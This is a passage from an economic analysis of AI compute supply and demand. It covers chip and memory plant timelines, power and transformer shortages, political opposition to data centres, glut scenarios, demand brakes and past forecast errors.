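TSMC is expanding cautiously. In October it raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44% but left its investment budget at $60 billion to $64 billion (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*). It has also sent staff to the United States to check whether its customers' customers have data centres and electricity ready for the chips they order (NOWnews, *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*, 2026). A chipmaker that overestimates demand can be left with an idle plant for years, so it makes sense for TSMC to build less than its customers ask for. *The AI infrastructure paradox* (Forss, 2026) argues more generally that announced demand is a poor guide to lasting investment.

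The table lists when the new plants should start, from upcurious, NOWnews and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026).

| Plant | Product | Expected start |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Tainan | Advanced processors | First half of 2027 |
| Micron, Idaho | Memory | Mid-2027 |
| TSMC, Arizona (second plant) | Advanced processors | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Micron, Tongluo | Memory | Fiscal 2028 |
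| TSMC, Tainan (another plant) | Advanced processors | First half of 2028 |
| TSMC, Japan (second plant) | Advanced processors | 2028 |

A new plant starts at a small fraction of its eventual output, so most of the relief would come in 2028. After that, the supply of machines that print the circuits may limit chip production. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said on a podcast summarised by Longport that the Dutch company ASML makes fewer than 100 of the most advanced machines a year.

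**Chip packaging** looks like the easiest shortage to fix. Chiam and colleagues explain that TSMC plans its packaging lines around its supply of wafers, since extra lines would have nothing to package, and that companies such as Amkor and Intel can do some of the packaging. TSMC's chief executive said in October that demand still exceeded supply, despite large expansions every year.

Electricity is the tightest limit in the United States. Morgan Stanley estimates that American developers will be 32 gigawatts short through 2028, about 34% of what they need, even after they install their own generators and fuel cells. The Tribune's *AI race may depend more on access to power, infrastructure* reports that the gap could reach 68 gigawatts by 2029. According to the same article, Morgan Stanley believes manufacturers are making more chips than there are places to put them, and warns that customers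 could delay or cancel orders.

Data centre developers face waits of three to four years for a grid connection in Northern Virginia, Frankfurt and London, and 80 to 100 weeks for large transformers, according to Bernstein analysts cited in Asianet Newsable's *Global data centre buildout to slow, cancellations to rise*. A large transformer ordered now would arrive in the second half of 2028 or just before. Bernstein expects the backlog to clear after 2027.

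**Construction** is going better than the power figures suggest. *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts that the world will add more than 50 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2027, about as much as it had built in total by 2024. The investor Brad Gerstner guessed 25. SemiAnalysis, where the three work, found more than 24 gigawatts due for delivery in 2027 at just 40 campuses, most of them over half finished. For Gerstner to be right, those campuses would have to be seriously delayed, or the hundreds of others would have to add almost nothing. The 50-gigawatt forecast includes data centres built for purposes other than AI. The bank Nomura expects 32 gigawatts of new AI capacity in 2027, up from an earlier estimate of 28, according to The Tribune's *AI chip demand stays strong, but component shortages emerge as next challenge*. The bank also expects shortages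 of circuit boards, capacitors and optical parts to get worse that year.

**Local opposition** became a larger risk in November, when Democrats who had campaigned against data centres won governorships in Texas, Georgia and Ohio. Of the 34 winning governors, 12 support bans or moratoriums, according to Associated Press' *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026). CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* counts 37 local ballot measures that restrict data centres. In Texas alone, 13 gigawatts of planned capacity are at risk. Gordon Johnson, an analyst quoted in Doan, Ford and Eckhouse's *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval*, expects projects with power, permits and steel to continue, and those with power but without state environmental permits to slip by 12 to 18 months.

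This affects 2028 and 2029 much more than 2027. Morgan Stanley expects about 5 gigawatts of American capacity to open a year late, in 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026). That is about 7% of the capacity the bank expected the world to add in 2028. Analysts at Jefferies think new rules in Texas are more likely to raise costs than to greatly reduce the number of projects, according to The Daily Upside's *The Lone Star State of Data Centers After Historic Texas Midterms*. The elections could hold back supply more than these estimates suggest if other states copy the moratoriums, because developers had counted on moving to places with fewer restrictions.

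Computing power depends on several parts at once, so a surplus of one can coexist with a shortage of compute. 华尔街见闻's *SemiAnalysis：现在GPU过剩，2028年数据中心就过剩了* reports SemiAnalysis' view that chips are now easier to get than powered sites, and that by 2028 this could reverse and leave too many data centres. Tokens would stay expensive if those data centres stood empty because memory and processors were short.

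### The case for a glut

A glut could occur even if AI meets expectations. SiliconANGLE's *Forecasting the AI bubble* (2026), an August analysis by Dave Vellante, argues that the bubble bursts if the shortage ends before use and cash flow catch up with what companies have committed to spend. In his view, bottlenecks hide this problem because, while every chip sells, nobody can tell how much customers would buy if chips were plentiful. We would therefore expect to see a shortage like that of 2026 before either a long scarcity or a glut.

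Long lead times can turn slower growth in demand into a surplus of computing power. Suppose cloud companies order capacity two years ahead and expect use to triple each year. They will have nine times today's capacity when it all arrives. If use only doubles each year, more than half of that capacity will stand idle, even though use will have quadrupled.

Contracts make this outcome more likely because companies can't easily stop what they have started. Ontiveros and colleagues count slightly under $1 trillion of binding data-centre leases signed in the first nine and a half months of 2026. They rightly cite these as evidence that the buildings will go up. The leases also commit tenants to pay even if they have too few customers.

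MacCarthy compares the build-out to railways and early internet networks, where investors built more than customers would pay for, and expects the contraction to hurt the whole economy. The internet network boom ended quickly. Shares in Corning, the largest maker of optical fibre, fell from nearly $100 in 2000 to about $1 in 2002, according to Fierce Network's *Will data centers follow fiber as the new tech 'glut'?* MacCarthy also notes that utilities' waiting lists include "phantom" data centres, because some developers ask several utilities for power for the same project. New rules have begun to remove these duplicates, which make demand for power look too high but don't affect the token counts or rental prices.

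The financial argument is that revenue must grow enormously to justify the spending. *After the AI Crash*, a policy paper from March 2026, cites an estimate that the industry needs $2 trillion of revenue a year. It compares this with 2025 revenue of $13 billion at OpenAI and $4 billion at Anthropic, but by August the two companies' combined annualised revenue had reached $105 billion. They would still need 19 times as much to reach $2 trillion by themselves, which would take about two years and eight months if revenue tripled every year. Google, Meta and others will earn part of that total. The paper also reported that Anthropic expected its first small profit no sooner than 2029. But without the charges for its donation programme, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

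Demand has therefore exceeded the figures sceptics used in the spring. The argument about timing still holds, because a company can multiply its revenue and yet have ordered too many chips.

### What could slow demand

**Budgets** are the most immediate limit on demand. The trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) noted around June that Amazon had removed an internal leaderboard of token use, that Microsoft had cancelled subscriptions to Claude Code, and that several companies had received unexpectedly large token bills. A leaderboard rewards employees for using tokens, so removing it should cut use that produces nothing, though nobody knows what share of total use that is.

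**Usage pricing** makes such limits easier to set, because a company that pays by the token can see which work is expensive. In the TraceLab recordings, the most expensive 1% of coding sessions accounted for at least 18% of spending. An employer that banned those sessions would save that much without affecting the other 99%. Whether a ban makes sense depends on what those sessions produce, and they may include the most valuable work.

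**Cheaper models** let customers cut their bills without doing less. Citadel Securities says a decline in Silicon Data's index of token spending may be a sign of this. It adds that lower prices can also bring in new uses, so demand for data centres can grow even as the average token gets cheaper. In November, token purchases for large models grew far faster than spending, which fits either explanation. Spending grew 8% that month. At that rate it would grow 2.5-fold in a year, close to the recent 2.6-fold growth in the world's 8-bit computing power, but one month is too little to establish a trend.

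**Weak returns** would slow demand the most, because they would affect even companies that can afford the bills. The best evidence comes from software, where agents are most common. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not keep pace either. If activity rose by the full 180%, programmers did 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, or more than twice as much per release.

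That result is consistent with two very different futures. Reviewing, testing and deciding what to build may be holding back releases, in which case agents that take over those steps would use many more tokens and produce more software. Or much of the extra code may have little value, in which case finance departments will eventually question the spending. Releases are also an imperfect measure, because counting them misses better internal tools and fewer bugs in released software. So far, the study shows that token use can grow much faster than the output customers would pay for. Companies can tolerate that gap while AI budgets are small, but it becomes hard to justify once they spend as much on tokens as on the programmers who use them.

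These brakes could end the shortage just by slowing growth in demand. In the crossing-date table, demand that grows 4.6-fold instead of tenfold never passes supply if software becomes twice as efficient at the same tasks each year.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts that efficiency would limit spending on chips have done badly so far. In 2024, Omdia expected the market for AI data-centre chips to grow from $78 billion that year to $151 billion in 2029, according to Evertiq's *AI data center chip demand to reach $151bn in 2029*. Omdia gave more efficient models as one reason for caution. Two years later, Nvidia sold $75.2 billion of data-centre products in one quarter, SiliconANGLE reports. The categories differ somewhat, but two such quarters would about equal Omdia's forecast for the whole industry in 2029. Galabov, who also works for Omdia, now says that efficiency isn't reducing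 the need for compute.

DeepSeek gave the efficiency argument its biggest boost in January 2025 by releasing R1, a cheap reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's. In February analysts at the bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft was cancelling data-centre leases, which they took as a sign of possible oversupply. In March Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, said he saw the beginnings of a bubble in data-centre construction.

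For several months prices seemed to support them. The one-year rent of an H100 fell by about 15% between late 2024 and October 2025, before the 60% rise. Anyone who had delayed an order in early 2025 because of DeepSeek would have been short of chips a year later. In November 2025, just as rents began to recover, *Policymakers Have to Prepare Now for When the AI Bubble Bursts* (MacCarthy, 2025) gave an earlier warning. One tight year doesn't refute a prediction of an eventual crash, but an investor who acted on it at once would have missed the boom in memory and chip profits.

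People who predicted scarcity have also revised their forecasts, always towards a longer or deeper shortage. In October 2025 SK hynix expected high-bandwidth memory to stay tight in 2027, according to 아시아경제's *'슈퍼사이클' SK하이닉스 "HBM, 2027년까지 공급 부족*. A year later it was forecasting a memory shortage to 2030. In November 2025 Morgan Stanley estimated the American power gap through 2028 at 13 gigawatts, according to Finance.ua's *До 2028 года ИИ и дата-центры вызовут дефицит 44 ГВт электроэнергии*. By September 2026 its estimate had risen to 32 gigawatts.

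The gap between Morgan Stanley's two estimates grew because expected demand rose by about 29 gigawatts in under a year, while expected supply rose by about 10. The first shortfall, 13 gigawatts, was about 20% of what data centres needed, which implies a total need of about 65 gigawatts and a supply of about 52. The second, 32 gigawatts, was 34% of the need, which implies a total need of about 94 gigawatts and a supply of about 62.

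All these errors come from one upswing, so they are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors would be. Forecasters who raise their estimates each time demand surprises them will be most wrong when demand falls. Memory makers know how quickly the market can turn. They went from losing money and halting construction in 2023 to record profits in 2026. That swing took about three years, and a forecast of shortage through 2030 covers a longer period.

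### A split market

Epoch AI expects the price of large models' tokens to rise when demand outgrows the capacity to serve them. Everyday users would then move to smaller models, and the largest ones would go to work that justifies the cost, such as coding. Epoch AI thinks everyday users wouldn't lose much, because efficiency is improving fast enough for small models to match today's best ones soon.

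Even in a severe shortage, AI could get cheaper for a company's customers who need only a fixed level of ability, while getting more expensive for those who use its newest models. If the rent of a chip rises 60% in a year, as the H100's did, but software cuts the compute needed for a fixed level of ability to a third, the cost of that ability still falls by almost half. But if each new frontier model needs 2.2 times as much compute per token as the one before, as a rule of thumb based on training compute suggests, the cost of a frontier token rises 3.5-fold over the same year.

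Citadel Securities saw signs of such a split by the middle of 2026. It expects use of frontier models to concentrate among companies that can afford the compute and have hard problems that are valuable to solve, while simpler models serve most of the economy until the physical limits ease. Google's decision in October to limit free users to its lightest model fits the prediction well.

November's price war fits it less well. OpenAI and Anthropic sell the best models, and they would have had little reason to discount them if those models were the scarce part of the market. The split may apply more to kinds of work than to kinds of model. Long agent sessions need far more memory than chats, even on the same model. If processors and electricity become easier to get in 2028 but memory chips stay scarce through 2029, long sessions will remain expensive on any model that stores its context inefficiently.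 Developers of products with persistent memory would then have good reason to carry over a page of notes instead of the full history.

Better designs could close that gap too, since models already differ at least tenfold in the cache they need for the same text. Delays in opening data centres could also close it. CNA's *Nvidia, Broadcom shielded as AI power crunch hits chip supply chain* reports that Morgan Stanley considers memory makers among the suppliers most exposed to such delays, because customers who can't install their chips may postpone or cancel orders. Memory, which has the longest waiting list of any part in 2026, could then be among the first to pile up unsold.
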